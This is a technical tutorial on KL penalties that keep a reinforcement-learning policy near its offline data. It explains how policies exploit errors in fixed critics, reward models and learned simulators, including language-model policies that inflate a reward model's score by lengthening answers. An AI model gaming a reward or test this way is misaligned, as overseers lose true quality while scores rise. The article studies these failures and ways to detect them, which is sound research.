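# KL penalties that keep an online reinforcement-learning policy near its offline data, and how fixed pretrained components fail away from that data

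## The policy, the recorded data and the parts that stay fixed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that better-rewarded actions become more likely. This trial and error is slow, and it can be dangerous with real machines or real people, so engineers often start from recorded data, such as logs of a human operator at work, and let the system practise afterwards. Some of the parts built from the recordings often stay unchanged during that practice. They are reasonably accurate in situations that resemble the recordings but can be badly wrong in others, and practice tends to lead the system into those other situations. A common precaution is the KL penalty, which reduces the reward by an amount that grows as the system's behaviour departs from a reference, usually some model of the recorded behaviour. KL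 stands for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced the underlying measure of difference in 1951.

### A robot arm and 200 demonstrations

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, recorded people steering simulated robot arms. Most of the terms used here come from one of their tasks, in which an arm must pick a drinks can out of a large bin and place it in a smaller one. One experienced operator provided 200 demonstrations, using a smartphone to control the arm.

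At every time step the arm is in a state s, which here consists of the pose of its gripper, the positions of the fingers and the location of the can (a harder version replaces the can's location with camera images). An action a is the next movement command. The reward r is 1 if the can has reached the target bin and 0 if it has not. A policy, written π(a|s), assigns a probability to every action in every state, and training aims for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

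J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where E is an average over the policy's attempts and the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a can that lands in the bin after 100 steps is worth about 0.37.

A single reward at the end gives no direct information about the hundred commands before it. Many methods therefore learn a critic, Q(s,a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Closing the gripper might have a value of 0.9 with the can between the fingers and 0.1 with the can beside them. To train the critic, the learning program takes one recorded step at a time, compares Q(s,a) with r + γQ(s′,a′), and reduces the difference. Here s′ is the next state and a′ is an action the policy would take there. The recordings contain s, a, r and s′, but not necessarily a′.

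The offline dataset is the collection of such steps (s, a, r, s′), complete before training begins. The behaviour policy is the distribution of actions in each state that produced the dataset, and usually nobody knows it exactly. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the distribution of actions given the state in the data, so it exists even when several people made the recordings. They estimate it by behavioural cloning, which fits a model to maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions.

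The estimate can miss a good deal because, as Mandlekar and colleagues point out, people may act on what happened earlier as well as on what is in front of them. On 300 demonstrations of the can task from six operators of mixed skill, a cloned policy that received only the current state succeeded in 86% of attempts, and one with a memory of earlier steps succeeded in 100%. With demonstrations from a single expert, the rates were 95% and 100%. These rates are on the high side because they come from the best checkpoint in each training run, averaged over three runs. Success rates are also only an indirect sign of how well either policy matched the operators.

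### From recordings to practice

Offline training uses only the offline dataset. In online training, the latest policy acts, and the resulting steps become new training data. Many online methods also store older steps in a replay buffer and reuse them.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a simple case to show what can go wrong when a policy learns only from recordings. Suppose the policy was trained on states with correct action labels and errs with probability ε in similar states. One mistake can put the arm in a position that no demonstration contains, where the error rate ε no longer holds and further mistakes follow. Over an attempt of H steps, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the training states come from the policy's own attempts, again with correct labels, the bound grows with Hε. Mandlekar and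 colleagues allowed 400 steps per attempt at the can task, so the two worst cases would differ by a factor of 400.

A policy's occupancy is how often it visits each state and action, and this shifts whenever the policy changes. An input is out-of-distribution for a component if it is rare or absent in that component's training data. As the policy's occupancy drifts away from the recorded data, every component trained on that data receives more and more out-of-distribution inputs.

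Offline-to-online training starts with pretraining on an offline dataset and continues with learning from new interaction. Li, Ni and colleagues give the usual motive in *RL Fine-Tuning Is a Stability–Plasticity Problem*: pretraining avoids resource-intensive exploration, while the online stage can improve on what the recordings contain. They see the same sequence in language models, which developers first train on example answers and then improve by reinforcement learning. Some methods keep mixing the offline dataset into the training batches during the online stage, which is called offline replay. Pretraining need not produce a critic. For example, *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) covers policies, including large robot models, that are pretrained by supervised learning alone and then learn online.

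### Why a part stays fixed, and which parts do

A fixed (or frozen) component is a pretrained part whose parameters do not change while the policy learns. The most obvious reason to fix one is to save computation, since a large image network may take far more computation to update than the small policy that uses its output. Developers may also lack the labels needed to update a component. For example, a reward model is a learned scorer that stands in for the true objective where no program can check success. Developers usually fit it to human preferences between pairs of outputs, so correcting it once the policy produces new kinds of output would require people to judge those too.

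Stability can also be a reason to keep a component fixed. In *ASPiRe* (2022), a method for reusing robot skills, a decoder network turns a vector of 10 numbers into a sequence of 10 actions. The method freezes the decoder before it finishes training the models that choose the vectors. If the decoder kept changing, the same vector would produce different actions as training went on, making it harder for those models to learn which vectors to choose.

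Finally, the old data may be gone. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, list storage, privacy, licensing and deployment requirements as causes, and their experiments suggest that updating a part without the old data can do more harm than leaving it alone. Their agents had a critic that kept learning and a model of the recorded behaviour that supplied or guided the choice of actions. On a cube-handling task, final success was 0.40 when the behaviour model kept imitating the agent's own recent actions and 0.85 when it stayed fixed from the start of online training. Keeping it fixed helped only if it could represent several distinct ways of acting in the same state. With a simple bell-shaped distribution over actions, performance collapsed even without the imitation.

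The parts that engineers fix most often differ in what goes in and what comes out.

| Part | Takes in | Puts out | Example in the can task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | a state and an action | an estimate of total future reward | the value of closing the gripper now |
| Reward model | an output or an attempt | a score | how well a person would rate the placement |
| Dynamics model | a state and an action | a prediction of the next state | where the can rolls after a push |
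| Skill decoder | a short vector | a sequence of actions | one complete reach towards the can |
| Perception encoder | camera images | a vector that summarises them | a compact description of gripper and can |
| Reference policy | a state | a probability for each action | the operator's likely next command |

A dynamics model can serve as a simulator in which the policy practises without using the real arm. Skill decoders often come with a second learned model, a prior over skills. Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, learn the decoder and the prior from offline experience and use the prior to guide later training. Mandlekar and colleagues' image-based policies typically had one encoder for the front camera and one for the wrist camera. *GROOT* (2023) describes fine-tuning a Minecraft agent's policy while keeping its visual encoder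 frozen. A critic, reward model or dynamics model can introduce wrong values into training, whereas a decoder restricts which movements the policy can make and an encoder restricts which differences it can detect.

### The KL divergence and the penalised objective

Suppose the arm can grasp the can from above, from the side or by the rim. The operator's habits give a reference policy, π_ref, with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for these grasps. A reference policy is the policy from which the penalty measures distance, and it may be a model of the behaviour policy, a pretrained policy or an earlier checkpoint. After some online training, the arm's policy, π, has probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1).

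The KL divergence is the expected log-ratio of the two probabilities, averaged under the first distribution:

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a|s) · ln( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )

For the three grasps, the KL divergence from policy to reference is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1). The terms are −0.168, 0.277 and 0, which sum to about 0.109. The result is in nats because the logarithms are natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence from reference to policy is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.4) + 0, or about 0.097 nats.

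The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The two directions give similar numbers here because the distributions are similar. But if the policy begins to use a fourth grasp to which the reference gives no probability, the divergence from policy to reference becomes infinite, while the divergence from reference to policy stays finite as long as the policy keeps some probability on each of the three old grasps.

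With this measure the penalised objective is

J_β(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ − β · D_KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π_ref(·|sₜ)) ) ]

The policy is trained to maximize reward minus a penalty of β for every nat of KL divergence between its action probabilities and the reference's in each state it visits. β is called the KL coefficient, and a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. Wu and colleagues write it as α, and other papers use τ.

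Suppose the critic's estimates for the three grasps are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1. The reference policy then has an expected value of 0.59 and the new policy 0.63, a gain of 0.04 at a KL divergence of 0.109 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.011, less than the gain, so the change raises the objective. At β = 0.5 the penalty is 0.055 and the change lowers it. The break-even β is about 0.37. The operator seldom grasped from the side, though, so the estimate of 0.8 rests on little data and may be wrong. The penalty is the same whether or not the estimate is right, so a β large enough to stop the policy from shifting toward an overestimated grasp will also stop it from making a real improvement of the same size.

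Recent methods use objectives of this kind. *ANCHOR* (2026) takes the policy from offline pretraining as its reference and reduces β to zero over the online stage. *PORL* (2026), a method for factory scheduling, reverses the usual order: it pretrains online, then fine-tunes offline, keeping one reference throughout fine-tuning.

### Update limits and entropy bonuses

Reinforcement learning programs often contain two other terms that resemble this penalty. One limits the size of each update. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved that a new policy performs at least as well as an estimate based on the states the old policy visits, minus C times the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. Here C = 4εγ/(1−γ)², and ε is the largest amount by which any action is better or worse than the policy's average. With γ = 0.99 and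 ε = 1, C is 39,600, and a penalty of that weight would allow only very small updates. TRPO instead keeps the average divergence from the old policy to the new one within a chosen limit δ.

An update limit keeps learning steady, but it doesn't keep the policy near its data, because each update is measured from the policy that the previous update produced. Suppose each update in the three-grasp example moves 0.1 of probability from the top grasp to the side grasp. Six updates turn (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Each update measures less than 0.05 nats from old to new, so a limit of 0.05 would allow all six, yet the final policy is 0.91 nats from the original reference.

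*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used successor to TRPO, as a variant that replaces TRPO's constraint with either a clipping rule or a penalty. That penalty also measures change from the policy just before the update. Work on language models uses such limits too. For example, *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the TRPO bound and notes that the guarantee holds with the KL divergence in either direction.

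The other lookalike is the entropy bonus. Entropy, H(π) = −Σₐ π(a|s) · ln π(a|s), is highest when all actions are equally likely. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, add a multiple of it to the reward at each step so that the policy explores widely and spreads its probability over actions that are equally good. In the can example the reference has an entropy of 0.80 nats and the new policy 0.94. An entropy bonus therefore rewards the same change of policy for which the KL penalty charges. The algebra makes the relation plain:

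D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) − Σₐ π(a|s) · ln π_ref(a|s)

A KL penalty in this direction combines an entropy bonus with a term that favours actions likely under the reference. It is equivalent to an entropy bonus only when the reference gives every action the same probability, because the second term is then constant.

All three can operate in one training run. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), which trains Minecraft agents, uses PPO with a clipping range of 0.1, an entropy term with weight 0.1, and a KL loss with weight 0.125 towards a frozen pretrained policy, averaged over the pretrained policy's action distribution. The KL loss follows *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), which pretrained a Minecraft policy on recorded play and then improved it by reinforcement learning. Without the KL loss, the VPT agent progressed no further than obtaining logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The paper suggests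 that while training was improving these early steps, the network probably lost later skills, such as crafting a wooden pickaxe, before it could earn any reward with them. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) kept PPO, replaced its entropy term with a KL loss towards the original VPT policy, and trained only small added layers and a value estimator. The KL loss was still important, even though most of the pretrained weights were frozen.

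## How fixed critics, reward models and dynamics models are exploited

Critics, reward models and dynamics models all affect training by making some actions look better than others. If a critic rates a good grasp too low, the policy uses that grasp less and misses some reward. If it rates a bad grasp too high, training keeps making that grasp more common for as long as the rating stands. Training a policy against a fixed component therefore also searches for inputs where the component's errors make actions look better than they are. Researchers call this exploitation, although the policy has no intent.

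### The highest of many noisy estimates

Suppose the arm can choose among n grasps that all have a true value of 0.6. The critic's estimate of each grasp carries an independent random error, eᵢ, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.1. Each estimate is right on average, but a policy that takes the grasp with the highest estimate also takes the largest error:

maxᵢ Q(s,aᵢ) = 0.6 + maxᵢ eᵢ

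| Grasps to choose from | Average error of the chosen grasp | Average estimate of its value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

The average error of the chosen grasp never exceeds σ√(2 ln n). This bound grows slowly with the number of choices, n, but in direct proportion to σ.

Exploitation does no harm here, since every grasp is equally good. It becomes harmful when the critic's estimates are much more accurate for some actions than for others. Suppose the operator often used ten grasps with a true value of 0.8, and the critic's estimates for them have a σ of 0.02. Another 100 grasps, which hardly appear in the recordings, have a true value of 0.4 and a σ of 0.2. The highest estimate averages 0.83 among the familiar grasps and 0.90 among the unfamiliar ones. About 80% of the time, the policy will pick an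 unfamiliar grasp, which succeeds half as often as a familiar one.

In practice the errors are correlated, because a network gives similar estimates to similar actions. A thousand nearly identical grasps therefore count as far fewer than a thousand independent draws, but the bias is still upward.

### How an overestimate spreads through a critic

A critic that is still training has a further problem, because it learns partly from its own estimates. The target for Q(s,a) includes Q(s′,a′), and a′ comes from the policy, not from the dataset. If no recorded step contains a′ in a state like s′, no observed outcome has corrected Q(s′,a′), and its value depends on how the network generalises from other actions. Earlier training has also moved the policy towards actions with high estimates, so a′ is more likely than most actions to be overestimated. The update then passes this error to Q(s,a), even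 if the dataset covers (s,a) well.

Using one estimate as the target for another is called bootstrapping. If Q(s′,a′) is too high by 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the step before it can inherit an error of 0.495, and an action 50 steps earlier an error of about 0.30. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, express the accumulation as a bound:

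ζₖ(s,a) ≤ δₖ(s,a) + γ · max_a′ E[ ζₖ₋₁(s′,a′) ]

Here ζₖ is the total error after k rounds of updates, and δₖ is the error that round k itself leaves. With δ = 0.01 everywhere and γ = 0.99, the bound rises to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, the whole range of values in the can task. Outside the recorded data δ may be much larger, because training never directly reduces the error there.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this failure "extrapolation error". They give two causes besides missing data. Where outcomes are partly random, a few recorded steps can give a wrong estimate of how often each outcome follows an action. Training also weights each error by how often the step occurs in the dataset, so a step that the operator rarely took has little influence on the critic even if the new policy takes it constantly.

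Their smallest example has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. Taking a₁ in s₀ earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The dataset contains one cycle of optimal behaviour, in which a₁ in s₀ leads to s₁ and a₀ in s₁ leads back to s₀. The estimator values an action by averaging over recorded uses of that action, with more weight on similar states. Since the dataset has only one use of each action, the estimator gives a₁ the value 1/(1 − γ²) in both states and a₀ the value γ/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99 these are about 50.3 and 49.7. Both values are correct for the recorded steps, but the policy now prefers a₁ in s₁ too, which is the wrong choice and never appears in the dataset.

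### Experiments on recorded data alone

Fujimoto and colleagues looked for the same failure in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, a standard method that trains a policy and a critic together. In each of three tests, one DDPG agent collected a million steps and a second agent learned from them without collecting any of its own.

In the first test, the collecting agent added heavy noise to its actions throughout training, so the data covered a wide range of states and actions. In the second, both agents learned at the same time from the same growing buffer. In the third, the data came from a fully trained expert. The second agent did much worse than the first in all three tests, and in the shared-buffer test the gap appeared in every trial. Its value estimates were unstable or diverged. With the expert data, the second agent soon drifted to actions unlike the expert's, its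 value estimates rose sharply, and it failed to learn the task.

Kumar and colleagues found the same when they trained soft actor-critic (SAC), the entropy-based method of Haarnoja and colleagues, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The policy's returns were negative, while the critic's values grew so large that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale. Larger datasets did not solve the problem, so ordinary overfitting probably isn't the cause. Levine and colleagues call the pattern "unlearning" because the return first improves and then falls sharply with more training.

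Data from a random policy should cause less trouble, since it leaves few actions untried. Fujimoto and colleagues found that DDPG could learn to swing up a pendulum, and to reach with a two-jointed arm, from only 5,000 random steps. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares SAC with behavioural cloning on both kinds of data, using results reported by the creators of the D4RL benchmark. On D4RL's scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

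| Simulated robot | SAC, random data | Cloning, random data | SAC, expert data | Cloning, expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 30.5 | 2.1 | −1.9 | 107.0 |
| Hopper | 11.3 | 9.8 | 0.7 | 109.0 |
| Walker2d | 4.1 | 1.6 | −0.3 | 125.7 |

On all three robots, SAC learned more from recordings of random movements than from expert recordings. Expert recordings contain few bad actions, so they provide little data for training the critic to rate those actions poorly. Cloning avoids this problem because it does not use a critic.

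### Critics that stop learning and critics that only watch

In all of these experiments the critic kept updating on data that its own policy had not collected. A wholly fixed critic does no further bootstrapping, so an error in one estimate cannot spread to others and the values cannot diverge. But every error it has at the start of practice is permanent. If it values a rim grasp at 0.9 and the can slips every time, the estimate stays at 0.9 even though the failures are logged.

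A fixed critic also goes out of date, because its estimates assume that the pretrained policy will choose all the later actions. Suppose that policy often dropped the can after a side grasp. The critic's low value for the side grasp is correct at first, but it stays low even after the policy has learned through practice not to drop the can.

Levine and colleagues point out that offline training evaluates the critic only at recorded states, so only the actions can be unfamiliar. During online practice, the arm also reaches states missing from the recordings, and the fixed critic is then used to evaluate unfamiliar actions in unfamiliar states.

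A critic that learns from its own policy's attempts can correct its overestimates. Fujimoto and colleagues explain that an overestimate leads the policy to try the action, and the worse-than-predicted result lowers the estimate. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of this feedback by training pairs of agents on 57 Atari games. Each agent learned a critic and chose the action with the highest estimate. The active agent played the game, and the passive agent trained on the same batches in the same order. The two differed only in their random starting weights.

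The passive agent generally failed to learn from data that was enough for its partner. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive critic strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

Ostrovski and colleagues then replaced the passive critic's bootstrapped targets with the active critic's. In the four games they tested, the passive critic no longer overestimated relative to the active one, but its performance improved only a little. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but does not cause it. They attribute the failure mainly to a flexible network generalising wrongly about actions that are rare in the data. Kumar and colleagues had put more weight on bootstrapping.

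In another experiment, they froze a trained agent and had a copy with identical weights continue learning from the frozen agent's play. Except in the easiest games, the copy's performance decayed rapidly, even though it started out near-optimal and all its data came from a policy identical to its initial one. The copy would have done better with no further training, so fixing a critic can do less harm than training it further on a narrow stream of data. Passive agents such as this copy did relatively better when the active agent took more random actions. A larger replay buffer mostly slowed the decline.

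### Reward models and outputs nobody has compared

A reward model does not usually learn from its own scores, so its errors do not spread by bootstrapping. Its weakness is that human judgements cover only certain outputs. Developers commonly fit the scorer, R, to pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The comparisons therefore determine score differences only among outputs like those the raters saw, which often come from an earlier policy or a different model.

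Suppose the raters saw answers of 50 to 200 words and, when two answers differed by 100 words, preferred the longer one 73% of the time. A scorer that is a linear function of length alone fits this by adding one point per 100 words, so it scores a 2,000-word answer 18 points above a 200-word one. Under the preference model, raters would almost certainly prefer the longer answer, though no rater judged an answer that long. Online training can raise the score just by making answers longer.

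*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that if a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, its best fit depends on which outputs the fitting data contains. Once the policy starts producing different outputs, that fit is generally no longer the best. Neither unlimited comparisons of the old outputs nor unlimited reinforcement learning would fix this. The paper interprets overoptimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls, as a result of this shift in outputs.

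Developers can measure the shift by testing a reward model on outputs from the policy being trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tests each reward model on outputs from the initial policy and on outputs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. It uses another reward model's scores as ground truth to avoid collecting new human labels.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracks a reward during the training of a policy, the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. The paper checks the policy's answers against an answer key that neither the training nor the reward uses. Across 25,600 answers per run, the reward separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.956, which means a randomly chosen correct answer scored above a randomly chosen incorrect one 95.6% of the time. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps.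 Answers became longer, but the reward did not rise with their length.

So a reward can stay accurate while the policy changes, at least over 100 steps on questions with definite answers. It is less clear how much of this was due to calibration, meaning the match between the reward's predicted probabilities and the true rate of correct answers, because both judges in the comparison scored correct answers too low, the less well-calibrated one by about twice as much.

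*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) gives evidence that distribution shift can do harm. It compares ordinary training with a fixed reward model to training that keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's latest responses. With the adaptive reward model, the policy improved faster on the true reward and did better on a separate evaluation set.

### Practising inside a learned simulator

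A dynamics model predicts one step at a time. To simulate a whole attempt, the program feeds each predicted state back in as the starting point for the next prediction, so errors compound. Suppose every prediction adds 1 mm of error to the can's position and also enlarges the existing error by 10%. After 10 steps the predicted position is off by about 16 mm, and after 50 steps by about 1.2 metres. Without the 10% growth, the error after 50 steps would be 50 mm.

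Policy training makes this worse because errors compound along the trajectories that the policy chooses, as the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes. If the model wrongly predicts that a can will stick to the side of an open gripper, simulated attempts with an open gripper will earn the reward, and training will produce more of them. The model may be accurate on average over the recorded data and still contain a few errors that the policy can exploit in this way.

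Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, dealt with this by training several dynamics models on the same offline dataset. MOPO, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues, lowers the predicted reward r̂ wherever the models are uncertain:

r̃(s,a) = r̂(s,a) − λ · u(s,a)

Here u is an estimate of the models' uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, ends a simulated attempt with a low reward when the models' predictions for a state and action differ too much. A KL penalty, by contrast, depends on how unusual an action is under the reference policy, not on whether the dynamics model can predict its outcome.

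More recent work uses large video models as simulators. The policies are often vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *WoVR* (2026) trains such policies in a learned dynamics model (also called a world model). It finds that training shifts the policy's actions, which creates a mismatch between the policy and the world model. It reduces this mismatch by refining the world model on the policy's behaviour as it changes.

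*WoVR+* (2026), a follow-up, describes simulated successes that fail on the real robot. The reward encourages the policy to exploit systematic errors in the world model instead of making progress on the task. Exploration can make this worse, because overly random actions make movements less smooth and harder for the world model to predict accurately. Accumulated error affects long tasks with several stages most.

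The training data can also make a world model too optimistic. According to *VLAW* (2026), successful demonstrations dominate the data for these models. A model trained on hundreds of examples of cans being lifted and hardly any of cans being dropped has little data from which to predict a drop. *VLAW* starts from a world model pretrained on DROID, a large robot dataset, and fine-tunes it on the policy's real attempts, including the failures.

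*HaWMPO* (2026) instead estimates how unreliable each simulated attempt is and reduces the influence of the unreliable ones on the policy. It consistently outperformed earlier methods across several groups of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark. This suggests that unreliable simulated attempts had hurt those methods' performance. The reliability estimate relies on hand-designed signals, such as inconsistent depth and deviation from the expected trajectory, which may miss some kinds of error, according to the paper.

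### Signs that exploitation has begun

The clearest sign of exploitation is a predicted value that rises while the measured return falls. To check for this, Fujimoto and colleagues drew 100 state-action pairs from the replay buffer, ran the current policy from each one to the end of the episode, and compared the discounted return with the critic's estimate. Kumar and colleagues plotted the difference between the two over training. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the best-performing algorithms on Atari games also had stable value estimates.

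A critic's value estimates can be a misleading sign of how well the policy performs. Ostrovski and colleagues found that passive agents played badly even when their critics did not overestimate compared with those of the active agents. Fujimoto and colleagues saw the reverse with BCQ, their method for keeping the policy to actions similar to the recorded ones. With slightly changed settings, its value estimates on HalfCheetah sometimes became unstable after 750,000 or more updates, yet the policy still performed well. The return is therefore worth measuring directly, even when the critic's estimates look normal.

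Another sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models that differ in their starting weights or training batches. The members should give similar answers where data is plentiful, but may not where it is scarce. To test how reliable this sign is, Fujimoto and colleagues trained ensembles of 4 and 10 critics on a million expert steps from Hopper, then trained a policy to choose the actions on which the critics disagreed least. The values became stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ. The larger ensemble estimated uncertainty better, but still not well enough. Low disagreement is weak evidence of accuracy because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

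Prediction error on fresh data is a more direct test, if the current policy collected the data. A dynamics model can predict held-out recordings accurately and still fail on states the new policy visits. According to the survey of video models, a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits. For the can task, an engineer could run 20 real attempts after every round of simulated practice and compare the can's actual path with the predicted one. If the error grows from round to round, the policy is leaving the region where the model is accurate. If the simulated success rate also rises, exploitation is a likely explanation.

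For reward models, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement among verifiers, and outputs with unusually high scores but weak independent support. It also advises testing the policy with something other than the reward model that trained it. This is easy when there is an answer key. Otherwise someone has to judge the new outputs, and it is best to start with the high-scoring ones because an exploited error will show up there first.

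## How fixed skill decoders and perception encoders limit a new policy

With a fixed skill decoder, a new policy can make only the movements the decoder can produce. With a fixed perception encoder, it can react only to differences the encoder preserves. Either network may also produce unpredictable outputs when its input is unlike its training data. Neither network rates actions, so they can't mislead a policy in the way a faulty critic can.

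### Choosing among recorded skills

Pertsch and colleagues call their method SPiRL, for skill-prior reinforcement learning. A skill is a sequence of H consecutive actions from the recordings, with H = 10 in the examples below. An encoder network turns a recorded sequence ā into a distribution q(z|ā) over a vector z of 10 numbers, and the decoder turns z back into H actions. Offline training of the two networks maximises

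E_q[ ln p(ā|z) ] − κ · D_KL( q(z|ā) ‖ N(0, I) )

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the recorded actions. The second pulls the encoded skills towards a standard normal distribution, so they gather around the origin. The second term's weight, κ, is separate from the KL coefficient β.

A third network, the skill prior p(z|s), learns which skills the recordings show in each state. Near the can, for example, it should favour closing the gripper over reaching across the bin. Training minimises D_KL(q(z|ā) ‖ p(z|s)), which becomes very large if the prior gives almost no probability to a recorded skill. The prior therefore learns to spread its probability over all the skills recorded in similar states.

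When practice begins, the decoder stays fixed and the policy chooses vectors, not motor commands. The robot carries out the H decoded actions, and then the policy chooses again. It maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ ( r̃ − β · D_KL( π(z|s) ‖ p(z|s) ) ) ]

Here r̃ is the total reward over the H steps, and the sum runs over the policy's successive choices. The penalty works as it does for single actions, with the skill prior as the reference policy. SPiRL adjusts β automatically to hold the divergence near a chosen target. The policy starts as a copy of the prior, and its critic learns from new experience throughout training.

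### Vectors that the decoder never received

The decoder trained only on vectors that the encoder produced from recordings, but the policy can send it others. SPiRL allows each of a vector's 10 numbers to lie between −2 and 2. If the encoded skills span half of that range in every dimension, they occupy at most (1/2)¹⁰ of the available space, or about 0.1%. The pull towards a normal distribution is meant to prevent large gaps, but it is weak, with κ set to 0.01 in two of SPiRL's tasks and 0.0005 in the third.

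If the policy picks a vector from a gap between the training vectors, the decoder still outputs 10 actions, but it was never trained to match them to a recorded sequence. A vector halfway between "close the gripper" and "move left" might produce a half-closed gripper that knocks the can over.

Without the KL penalty, soft actor-critic training pushes the policy towards such vectors, because its entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its choices evenly over the whole range. Pertsch and colleagues tested this by starting a policy from the skill prior, then training it with the entropy bonus in place of the penalty. The policy quickly moved away from the prior, and learning slowed substantially.

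The SPiRL paper attributes the slow learning to poor exploration, not to unfamiliar skill vectors. A familiar skill can also be wrong for the state, and in a maze, randomly drawn skills often ended in collisions with walls. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the prior steers the policy away from both unfamiliar vectors and familiar skills that don't suit the state. In either case, the main harm is wasted practice, because SPiRL's critic keeps learning and can correct its estimates.

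SPiRL's main experiments compare the full method with a policy that uses the same kind of fixed skills but no prior. The new task always differs from the recorded ones.

| Recordings | New task | With skill prior | Without skill prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85,000 routes through small random mazes | Reach a goal in a maze four times larger | Reaches the goal | Never reaches the goal |
| 37,000 sequences with five blocks | Stack as many of 11 blocks as possible | 3.5 blocks on average | Rarely stacks a block |
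| 400 human-controlled sequences in a kitchen | Four familiar subtasks in a new order | Completes all four | Stalls after one |

Each method had only three training runs, but the differences are large. The fixed skills alone did no better than learning from scratch. A penalty towards a prior over single actions was also insufficient, and the kitchen policy trained that way completed two subtasks. The method needed both the ten-step skills and the prior.

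Performance also depended on the quality of the recordings. The average fell from 3.5 blocks to 2.0 when random movements replaced half of the block-stacking data, and to 1.0 when they replaced three quarters. The decoder and the prior learned from the same data, so it is unclear from this result which of them degraded more.

### When the recorded skills are not good enough

In SPiRL's kitchen task, an action has nine numbers, so a sequence of 10 actions has 90. The decoder computes all 90 from the 10 numbers in z. Its possible outputs therefore form at most a ten-dimensional surface in a 90-dimensional space, and training places that surface close to the recorded movements. If the new task needs a movement far from the surface, further training of the policy that chooses z will not produce it.

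*Skill-Critic* (Hao, Weaver and colleagues, 2024) lets the decoder change. It trains one policy, π(z|s), to choose a skill and another, π(a|s,z), to choose each action within that skill. The second policy starts as a copy of the pretrained decoder and has its own KL penalty for moving away from it. To make the KL divergence finite, the method replaces the decoder's single output with a normal distribution centred on that output, with a standard deviation σ that the developer chooses.

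*Skill-Critic* compares its method with SPiRL on tasks for which the recorded skills were incomplete or poor. In the first task, the recordings contained only right-angled movement through mazes, but the new mazes had diagonal and curved passages. SPiRL reached the goal slowly, along jagged paths. *Skill-Critic*'s method learned to move diagonally and reached the goal much faster.

The second task was a corner in the racing game Gran Turismo Sport, with 40,000 low-speed recordings of the game's own controller. SPiRL took 36.4 seconds and hit the walls, probably because its skills came from slow driving. *Skill-Critic* took 27.2 seconds, close to the controller's 26.1 seconds at full speed. In two robot tasks, one with a more slippery table and one with a tray that the recordings lacked, *Skill-Critic* again earned more reward than SPiRL.

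The penalty on the second policy was essential to these gains. When Hao and colleagues replaced it with an entropy bonus in the diagonal maze, the policy explored poorly. The choice of σ also mattered, because it determines the price of a change. If the policy keeps the same σ and shifts its average action by d, the divergence is d²/(2σ²) nats. For a shift of 0.1:

| ln σ | Divergence for a shift of 0.1 | Result in the diagonal maze |
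|---|---|---|
| −5 | 110 nats | Too constrained to improve the skills |
| −3 | 2 nats | Improved the skills and kept what was useful |
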